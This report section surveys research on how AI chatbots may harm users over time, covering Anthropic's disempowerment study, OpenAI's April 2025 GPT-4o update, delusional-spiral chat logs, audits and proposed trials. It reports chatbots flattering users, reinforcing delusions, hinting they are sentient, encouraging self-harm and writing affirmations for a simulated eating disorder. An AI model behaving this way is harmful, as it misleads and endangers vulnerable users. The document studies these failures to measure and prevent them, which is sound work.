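An assistant that confirms a delusion breaks an ordinary rule about accuracy, but one that writes a complete message for a user to send to an ex-partner may break no rule. Some users who sent such messages returned to say they regretted it. One wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition." The researchers found signs of distorted actions like these in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that people had adopted false beliefs in 0.048%. They regard both as likely minimums because people may not return to tell Claude what happened.

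The study doesn't count lost skills unless they affect a person's judgment or ability to act on their values, so the analyst who forgets how to build spreadsheets would probably not appear in these figures.

### What a single transcript leaves out

The researchers rated each conversation without linking it to the user's other conversations. Someone might start a new chat for every decision, such as whether to send a text or accept an invitation. Each chat would probably be rated mild, even if a month of them together would fit the description of severe. The rates are also per conversation, not per person. If everyone affected had ten such conversations a day, the 76,000 would come from 7,600 people.

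Anthropic acknowledges a similar gap in its safeguards. They work mainly "at the individual exchange level", so they can miss patterns that develop over time. Anthropic suggests studying users instead of isolated messages.

Labelling errors matter a lot when counting rare cases. Another version of Claude did the labelling, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rating of "severe" counts as agreeing with a rating of "moderate". Moderate potential for distorted beliefs was about five times as common as severe potential. If the labelling model had wrongly rated one in ten moderate cases as severe, more than half of the cases labelled severe would be mistakes. Errors in the other direction would cause severe cases to be missed, and the initial filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The researchers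 warn against treating their rates as precise.

### Higher ratings and a rising trend

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in a different sample, more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

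People were discussing more personal topics by the end of the period, but the flagged share also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Better models could also produce the trend by removing other complaints. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are flagged and 300 of the rest are complaints about basic errors. If a new model eliminates those 300 complaints, the flagged share rises from 5% to 7.1%, although the number of flagged conversations is still 50.

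Flagged conversations also got a higher proportion of thumbs up than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, often by expressing regret. They stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. People can object only to harm they notice, so rewarding a system based on user feedback has a serious weakness when the system also changes those users.

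The ratings apply to whole conversations, so they don't show whether users would have preferred a different reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic-style training uses to score replies, using 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies didn't change the share of disempowering ones much.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

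OpenAI's GPT-4o update, described at the start of the report, combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward used in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update tested well in areas such as mathematics, coding and general chat. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, who are not the people most at risk from flattery. OpenAI judged trial users' reactions partly by their thumbs-up ratings. It had just trained the model to earn such ratings, so good results were weak evidence that the model was better in other ways. The company later said launching was "the wrong call".

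Users soon reported that ChatGPT praised almost any idea, and VentureBeat (2025) described it supporting delusions and destructive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case from Bloomberg in which somebody pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and it wrote them.

OpenAI first tried to limit the damage by changing the model's standing instructions, and began restoring the previous version the next day. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

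OpenAI's evaluations missed the sycophancy, but in its first statement OpenAI also blamed its failure to consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Testing single replies for sycophancy would address only the first problem. The update is good evidence that rewarding approval can contribute to flattery at scale, but poor evidence about lasting effects on users, because OpenAI withdrew it within days and the company's two accounts include no measurements of whether anyone's beliefs or habits changed.

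### Logs from people who reported harm

Researchers have obtained longer chat histories from people who believe a chatbot harmed them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 such users, many of them reached through a support group. A language model labelled every message using 28 categories. It labelled 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as claiming or hinting that the chatbot was sentient.

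In a typical spiral, the chatbot restated the user's idea, praised it and called it enormously important. Some users came to believe they had made scientific breakthroughs, and others that they had awakened a conscious being. Many of the replies were false or sycophantic and would have failed a check even if judged individually. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in only 56.4% of their responses to 69 messages about suicide or self-harm, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. One of the 19 users died by suicide.

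These logs can't show how common such spirals are, because Moore and colleagues left out logs with no sign of delusions. The study also had no comparison group. If one person in 10,000 developed delusions each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots, that would include 50,000 of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in April 2025, and many of their chat logs might look much like these.

The labels also need careful reading. Moore and colleagues found sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, but their definition includes summarising what the user has just said, which good listeners also do. Two researchers checked all 133 messages that the model had labelled as violent thoughts and agreed with only 82 of the labels.

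Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Such messages may keep people chatting, or people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to express affection.

### Who influences whom

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used almost the same messages to ask whether the chatbots influenced the users or merely echoed them. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later delusional messages more likely, and the effect then fades. After *n* turns by the speaker being influenced, what remains is

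$$\beta e^{-\lambda n}$$

where β is the initial strength and λ the rate of fading. Strength here is measured in log-odds, a scale on which adding 0.7 roughly doubles the odds. The last column follows from their estimates.

| Influence | Initial strength | Turns until it halves | Left after three turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
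| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.42 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.55 |

A user's delusional message has a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. The chatbot's own delusional messages then help keep the subject going. Starting a new chat might interrupt this, but some users wrote elaborate messages to restore "their" chatbot's personality in each new conversation.

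The model fitted the logs much better when it included the chatbots' influence on users than when it left this out. This is stronger evidence of feedback than a simple correlation because the model accounts for the order of messages and for what each speaker said earlier. But if someone spends an hour on a design for a faster-than-light engine, both sides may keep making implausible claims because the topic hasn't changed. The chatbot's earlier messages would then help to predict the user's later ones without having caused them. Mehta and colleagues accept that their method can't rule out such explanations, and they consider it unethical to run an experiment that deliberately varies the chatbot's behaviour.

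Interviews can add information about what happened outside the chat. In *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who had been through such spirals. Some had rejected their families' concerns, and rejecting them would remove the outside information that can stop a spiral in the formal model. However, people recalling a painful episode months later may remember it as more coherent than it was.

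Moore and colleagues note that two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging harms that included dependency, delusions and suicide. The filings don't establish that the allegations are true or show how common such harms are.

### Asking a chatbot what to think

Most people who bring personal questions to a chatbot never experience anything like a delusional spiral. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) looked for a milder change in how people ask. A user who asks "Does this text mean that she is upset?" treats the chatbot as an *oracle*, an authority that supplies the judgment. Asking for a few ways to interpret the text leaves the judgment to the user. Requests for a moral verdict, a decision or a finished personal message also treat the chatbot as an oracle.

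The researchers built a tool that let 52 people donate the labels from their chat histories, covering 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. The proportion of oracle requests rose fairly steadily over that time (its correlation with the date was 0.80), though the correlation does not show how large the rise was. Unlike the study of Claude, this one followed individuals across conversations, but the sample was small and selective. Of the 932 people who started the recruitment survey, 139 qualified and only 52 finished.

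Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named the role they most often gave the chatbot. On average, they ranked making decisions fourth among their uses, but it was the most common. After seeing their results, 23 said they used AI more than they would like and 25 said their use was about right. Some of that regret might have come from the report itself, which sorted their questions into "tell me what to think or do" and "help me work it out myself", although the researchers tried to keep the wording neutral.

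Cheng and colleagues also reanalysed the messages from Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, which randomly assigned people to different chatbots. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot and 5.5% of messages to the challenging one, compared with 4.4% for the neutral one. This is causal evidence for part of a feedback loop, because the chatbot's behaviour changed what people asked it. It suggests that removing sycophancy may not be enough, since a chatbot that contradicted people had a similar effect.

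The evidence that the habit grew over the three weeks is weaker. The rise in oracle requests was statistically significant with the sycophantic chatbot (a correlation of 0.62 over 12 sessions) but not with the neutral one (0.40). With so few sessions, the difference between those two correlations could easily be due to chance. The trial also doesn't show that asking for a verdict left anybody worse off.

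### A year of loneliness and chatbot use

In the 12-month survey described in the previous section, Folk and Dunn questioned adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia every four months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that loneliness predicted later chatbot use, and chatbot use predicted later loneliness, when the researchers asked how emotionally isolated people felt.

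When the researchers used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted feeling less connected. They describe their analyses as exploratory, though they also asked about events such as break-ups and moving house, which makes some alternative explanations less likely.

Even if isolation and chatbot use cause each other, the loop need not run out of control. If one extra point of isolation raised later chatbot use by 0.2 points, and one extra point of use raised later isolation by 0.2, the first round of the loop would add only 0.04 points of isolation and the second 0.0016. Average use for social purposes didn't change significantly during the year, so there was no sign of a runaway loop across the whole sample. A small group could still have been getting steadily worse while others cut back.

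### Whether dependence is an addiction

People who say they depend on chatbots often mean something different from what clinical questionnaires measure. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 25, and 74 agreed that they felt dependent. Yet existing scales, many of which draw on addiction research, did not classify those 74 as dependent. Participants described dependence as constant use, a wish for efficiency and a habit of delegating, and they worried about losing abilities. This dependence is closer to the problem in the spreadsheet example than to a compulsion.

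Estimates of dependence therefore vary with the questions researchers ask. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence on the researchers' own questionnaire, compared with about a quarter of Milton and colleagues' participants. Self-reports are also unreliable if people misjudge their habits as badly as the 52 donors did.

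Researchers also disagree about whether heavy use is an addiction. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose treating it as a possible behavioural addiction that could interact with a vulnerability to psychosis. PsyPost describes an analysis of 334 forum posts and comments in which users reported that chatbots dominated their thoughts and that they had failed to quit. However, people who post about being unable to stop are not a representative sample of chatbot users. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues (2025) question the concept of chatbot addiction, arguing that there is too little evidence of negative consequences or impaired functioning in users. Milton and colleagues warn that borrowing from addiction research risks treating some ordinary chatbot use as an illness.

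A person can still find it costly to do without a chatbot, much as a commuter with no bus service depends on a car.

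## Testing for harm that single outputs do not show

Suppose reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen replies from an assistant and none breaks a given rule. By a standard rule of thumb (3 divided by the number of replies checked), they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of replies break it. This estimate applies only to the version they tested, the kinds of conversation they sampled and the violations they could recognise. It is valuable for a rule against giving dangerous instructions, where one bad reply can do all the harm.

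Finding nothing unacceptable in a sample of an assistant's outputs doesn't show that the assistant is safe to use every day for a year. Li and colleagues warn against this inference and argue that a claim about sustained use needs evidence about sustained use. They use the term *trajectory neglect* for underestimating harms that depend on a history of use. Sampling whole conversations doesn't help if the reviewer grades only the final answer.

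This argument concerns what evidence can support, so it holds however rare such harm is, and it gives no grounds for thinking that any particular assistant is harmful. A critic could object that acting on it would delay useful products while researchers run ever longer studies. Li and colleagues answer that the evidence required should depend on the product. A tool for one isolated task needs far less testing than a personal adviser that remembers its users, and developers can try reversible safeguards while researchers gather stronger evidence.

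### Scripts and simulated users

The easiest way to test more than single replies is to use a scripted conversation, in which the evaluator writes all the user's messages in advance. Every model receives the same messages, so the comparison is fair, and the test can show whether a model's behaviour gets worse as the conversation grows.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) describes a test that OpenAI published in October 2025, using conversations about suicide and self-harm that ran to 40 turns. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as conversations grew longer, while the October version was more stable. Newer multi-turn testing methods tend to use only five turns, according to Morrin, but harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks.

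A scripted test conversation of any length leaves out feedback through the user, because the user's messages are fixed in advance. The tenth message is the same whether the first nine replies calmed the user or agitated them. A simulated user reacts to the replies, so the test can include feedback, but the strength of that feedback depends on how well the simulator imitates people.

The nonprofit Transluce used this method in *Announcing Transluce's Mental Health Evaluation* (2026), running more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users in crisis and 77 model variants. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. This is good evidence of improvement, because every model can be tested with the same simulated users. The percentages aren't rates among real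 users, since Transluce designed many of the simulated users as difficult edge cases.

Researchers can also use simulations to look for slower problems, such as lost skills. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, scored ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. The models did worst at supporting learning, where they avoided the undesirable behaviours in only 16.3% of evaluations. That is a warning for people like the analyst with the spreadsheets. But the benchmark measures how models behave, and because its users were simulated, it could not test whether people lose skills.

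### The Princeton audit

Most automated tests reach a model through its *API*, the programming interface software developers use. Most people use a chat website or app, which may add standing instructions, filters and other layers. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, checked whether models behave the same way in both settings.

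The researchers started 20-turn conversations from 14 opening messages about conspiracy theories, delusions, mania and pseudoscience. They tested each opening message on both ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, through both the API and the website, for a total of 56 conversations and 1,120 replies. Kimi K2, another language model, played the user, and research assistants copied every message by hand in the website conversations. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded each reply for four good behaviours, such as pushing back or referring the user to help, and four bad ones, such as sycophancy or reinforcing a delusion. Each behaviour's score combines how often it occurred with how strong it was.

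| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, API against website | Nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API |
| ChatGPT-4o, referrals to help | 40 times as frequent on the website |
| ChatGPT-5, API against website | A smaller gap, with the website worse |
| Website, ChatGPT-4o against ChatGPT-5 | Three times as much bad behaviour from ChatGPT-4o |

An API test would therefore have made ChatGPT-4o look worse than the product people used and ChatGPT-5 look better, exaggerating the improvement between them. On the website, ChatGPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per reply.

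Averaged over a conversation on the website, the two models referred users to help about equally often, but the timing also differed. ChatGPT-4o's referrals peaked around the fourth turn and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation went on. A user who gets worse over 20 turns would need referrals to become more frequent.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from early October 2025 with an earlier run of the same prompts from mid-August. ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August, and roughly the reverse in October. An update to ChatGPT's default model, launched on 3 October, may well explain the reversal. OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-5 system card (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, compares that update with the August version. A sound test result can stop applying when the developer changes the model,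 so each result needs a date and a version. But Kirgis and colleagues go too far when they conclude that testing is "practically for naught" if the product can change so much under the same name.

The audit is small, with one conversation per prompt in each condition, and the two human graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 on individual behaviours). It used temporary chats, so it couldn't test memory. After ChatGPT-5 urged the simulated user to seek help, the user kept typing while reporting that it had called a crisis line, ridden in an ambulance and arrived at hospital, which a real user is unlikely to do. ChatGPT-5 went along with this.

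Newer evidence on whether models are safer in consumer apps than through the API is mixed. Transluce, which had special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, found that recent models are not generally safer in the apps, apart from banners that point to sources of help. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports that the models handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than their predecessors, and that changes to the standing instructions on claude.ai largely fixed this. A company building its own app on these models wouldn't automatically get that protection.

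### Could better rules be enough?

An assistant can affect its user only through its outputs, so it is reasonable to think that a harmful trajectory must leave traces in them and that a good enough rule would find those traces. Such a rule could cover a whole history of outputs, for example by limiting how often an assistant endorses the same unsupported suspicion. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, comparing replies to users with opposite views would expose the truthful sycophant without measuring users' beliefs.

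Choosing the rule is difficult because the designer needs to know how outputs change the state, as with the safe regions and budgets described earlier, and only studies of people can show this. If trials showed that hints preserve a learner's skill and full answers erode it, a simple test could then count hints. Medicine similarly uses cholesterol levels as a stand-in for heart attacks. The designer needs to recheck the stand-in when the users or the product change, because the link between hints and skill might not hold.

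Some harms may leave nothing in the text that a rule could be used to detect. In the example of the recipe that replaced a phone call to a sister, the transcript contains only a good recipe. Morrin also doubts transcripts on clinical grounds, because two people can write similar messages while one is calm and the other is highly agitated, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least. Morrin proposes asking people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view and how strongly they want to continue, then finding out how they slept. Clinicians could also collect reports of suspected cases, with transcripts that patients agree to donate, and link them to health records.

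### Tests that follow people

| Test | What it observes | Main cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted conversation | Replies as a conversation grows | Very low | The user can't react |
| Simulated user | A loop with an artificial user | Computing and grading | Real people may react differently |
| Audit through the real interface | The product people use | Staff time | Few conversations, and the product changes |
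| Repeated surveys | Changes in the same people | Months of waiting, and dropouts | Can't separate cause from coincidence |
| Held-out group | The effect of a feature over months | Some users go without it | Effects that reach the held-out group too |
| Staggered release | The effect of a feature as it arrives | Little, if a gradual launch was planned anyway | The comparison ends once everyone has it |
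| Deactivation | What changes when people stop | Payments to participants | Effects that outlast the system |

With a *held-out group*, the developer withholds a feature from a random share of users for months after everyone else gets it. In a *staggered release*, random groups of users get the feature at different dates, and those still waiting serve as the baseline. This partly addresses the objection about delay, because most users get the feature while the study runs, but the first groups get it before anyone knows its effects.

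Surveys are the easiest of these studies for outsiders to run, but people don't always notice how they are changing. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, eight of whom also kept a diary for four weeks. Most had started with practical tasks, and many didn't notice when their use became more personal. One said, "I actually don't remember how I got started." Asking this group how their use has changed would get poor answers, so it is safer to ask what they did this week and ask again a month later.

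Several people in that study had stopped therapy because they couldn't afford it, so a good therapist would be the wrong baseline for judging their chatbot.

Following people over months raises a worry about surveillance, since conversations with chatbots can be extremely private. Li and colleagues accept that looking for harmful patterns can itself require sensitive histories, and call for consent, short retention and collecting as little as possible. Fried and Mills (2026) report in *AI safety gaps* that, for Transluce's study, developers scanned a week of user chats and passed on anonymised patterns instead of the conversations. This made the simulated users more realistic, but a week of patterns doesn't show what happens to one person over a year.

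If researchers randomly assign which users get a feature, they can test whether it makes people lonelier without reading any chats. They need to know only who had the feature and how lonely each person is. They would need the chats to explain how the feature had that effect, but they could ask a smaller group of volunteers for them.

### A trial of an assistant with memory

An assistant might remember what users tell it about the people in their lives. The three-week sycophancy trial by Ibrahim and colleagues couldn't measure the effect of this memory because it reset the history after every conversation. A trial of memory could work as follows.

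The researchers first name the state. Here it has two parts, the assistant's stored notes and the user's habit of bringing quarrels to it.

They then draw the suspected loop. A user complains that their sister is selfish, and the assistant stores the complaint. When the sister next replies late, the assistant takes the delay as another sign of selfishness. The user feels understood, talks to the sister less and brings the next quarrel to the assistant, again telling only one side of the story. Every reply could be a fair reading of what the user has said.

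Part of this loop is easy to check before recruiting participants. *PersistBench* (2026) defines *memory-induced sycophancy* as a failure in which stored beliefs or traits sway an answer that shouldn't depend on them. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether assistants ignore, limit, update or use a memory as each case requires. If the sister's supposed selfishness never affects later replies, the loop can't operate through the stored notes, though it could still operate through the user's habits.

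The researchers must next choose a measure of harm, before seeing any results. They could measure participants' satisfaction with their close relationships every week. Critics could object that this lets researchers decide how other people should live, since someone who sees less of a cruel sister may be better off. To address this, the researchers can ask participants at the start which relationships they want to protect, and at the end whether they welcome what changed. They need both answers because Carroll and colleagues' examples show what can go wrong when only a person's earlier or later views count.

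The baseline is the same assistant without memories about other people, though it can still remember the user's job and food allergies. Comparing against a group with no assistant would instead test whether people are better off having one at all. The researchers randomly assign which users get an assistant with memories about other people and keep everything else the same. If they also made its tone warmer, they couldn't tell which change caused the result.

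After eight weeks, they turn the memory off for a random half of the people who had it, and follow everyone for another four. They can then compare people who kept the memory, people who lost it and people who never had it, which separates the part of the effect that goes away after removal from the part that stays. If satisfaction at week twelve is 0.10 standard deviations lower among people who kept the memory than among people who never had it, and 0.06 lower among people who lost it, more than half of the harm remains four weeks after removal. A trial that only took memory away would have found an effect of 0.04, the difference between people who kept it and people who lost it.

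None of this yet shows feedback. To test for it, the researchers can take the opening messages of conversations from week eight, with the users' consent, and send them all to one copy of the assistant that has no memories. Users were randomly assigned to have memory or not, and the same copy answers everyone. So if it sides with users from the memory group more often, the earlier replies must have changed those people in a way that now changes the outputs. The researchers can then send the same messages with and without the stored notes to measure how much the notes add.

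Finally, the team needs to decide in advance when to stop. If it tests for harm at the usual 5% level at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, it will find harm about 14% of the time when there is none. Requiring a *p*-value below about 0.016 at each point brings this false positive rate back to 5%. Participants in serious distress need help straight away, regardless of the average results.

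### How many people a trial needs

For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}\approx\frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

where *d* is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level. The 0.84 comes from a power of 80%, which means that the trial would detect a real effect of that size four times out of five. An effect of 0.20 needs about 390 people per group. An effect of 0.10, about the size found when people gave up AI for two weeks, needs about 1,570, because halving the effect quadruples the number.

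Researchers need fewer people if they measure them before the trial as well as after it. If the two measurements have a correlation of *r*, the researchers need only 1 − *r*² as many people. With a correlation of 0.7, the 1,570 people per group fall to about 800. But some people will drop out. Ibrahim and colleagues lost 15.7% of the people in their AI groups over three weeks, and at that rate the researchers would have to recruit 950 people per group to finish with 800. The memory trial has three groups, so it needs about 2,850 people, and probably more because it lasts four times as long as Ibrahim and colleagues' study.

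That study would be large for a university but small for a company with hundreds of millions of users. It would be useful even if it found no effect. A trial with 80% power to detect an effect of 0.10 has a margin of error of about 0.07, so an estimate of zero would make any harm larger than 0.07 unlikely. The researchers should decide beforehand how much harm would be too small to matter, since a result that is not significant can just mean that the trial was too small.

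Detecting rare harms takes much larger trials. If a feature doubled the share of users who develop a delusion, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, a trial would need about 23,500 people per group to detect the increase reliably. Such an effect may not show up in averages at all. For harms this rare, the clinical reports that Morrin proposes may be the only practical early warning, even though they can't prove what caused a case.

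### Effects that spread between people

The tests so far assume that an assistant affects only its user, a weakness the feed experiments shared. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system can harm people who have never used it, as when a sycophantic chatbot makes a user less willing to settle a conflict with them. In the memory trial, the sister might suffer most, but she would not have received a survey.

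The spread can also hide an effect. If assistants make people less available to their friends, and some of those friends are in the comparison group, both groups become lonelier and the difference between them shrinks.

One remedy is to randomise whole groups, such as workplaces or schools, so that most of a person's contacts get the same version. People in the same group tend to be alike, so each one adds less information. With *m* people per group and a correlation of ρ between them, the number of people required is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. For workplaces of 50 people and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is 1.98, and the 1,570 becomes about 3,100 people in 62 workplaces on each side. Another option is to give the feature to 20% of people in some towns and 80% in others. Comparing people who don't have the feature across the two kinds of town shows how much of the effect spreads.

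To test for feedback loops through training data, the researchers would also have to train a separate model on each group's conversations, and keep the models and their data separate for several rounds of training. If the company instead trained its next model on conversations from both groups, any change in how one group writes would reach the other through that model. Training separate models is expensive, but it is the only one of these designs that tests the whole loop.

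### What developers test

In October 2025, OpenAI began reporting a test of emotional reliance, which checks whether a model's replies break OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence. Because the test examines replies, it doesn't measure whether anybody has become dependent. OpenAI built it from cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

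Newer tests focus more on how conversations develop. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, covers both MentalHealthBench, which more than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop, and mental health tests with adversarial simulated users. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) acknowledges that most earlier evaluations focused on emergencies and left a gap in everyday conversations, where slow changes are perhaps more likely. OpenAI has also tried to match real conditions. The system card for its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 says the company runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because the vast majority of use happens there.

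Anthropic reports single-turn and multi-turn results separately, and a model can do worse on one without doing worse on the other. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic added a multi-turn test on elections, and the model gave fewer failed and borderline replies than Opus 4.8.

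These tests can catch a model that gets worse during a conversation, which single-reply tests would miss, but they still grade what the model writes. Li and colleagues want developers to state which patterns of use, groups of people and follow-up periods their evidence covers, and to let users report a harmful sequence without pointing to one offending sentence.

### What European law asks for

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, explicitly covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers of these systems must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any such loops with suitable safeguards. High-risk uses include credit scoring and educational admissions.

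The duty was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 15(4) covers feedback loops through data better than loops through people. It comes close to describing a lender that keeps updating its model on defaults that its own interest rates helped cause. A lender that freezes its model and replaces it every year might argue that the system doesn't "continue to learn", although the retraining loops described earlier work through this kind of periodic replacement. Most general-purpose chatbots aren't high-risk systems under the Act, and a user's growing dependence on one isn't obviously a biased output.

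The Digital Services Act comes closer to requiring companies to examine trajectories. Once the Commission has designated an online platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, its provider must assess the service's systemic risks every year, and also before introducing features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessment must cover serious harm to people's mental and physical wellbeing, effects on elections and public debate, and how recommender systems contribute to these risks. A platform can't meet this duty just by showing that each post was legal. But the Act doesn't require a randomised comparison, and it covers a chatbot only if the service counts as a platform or a search engine.
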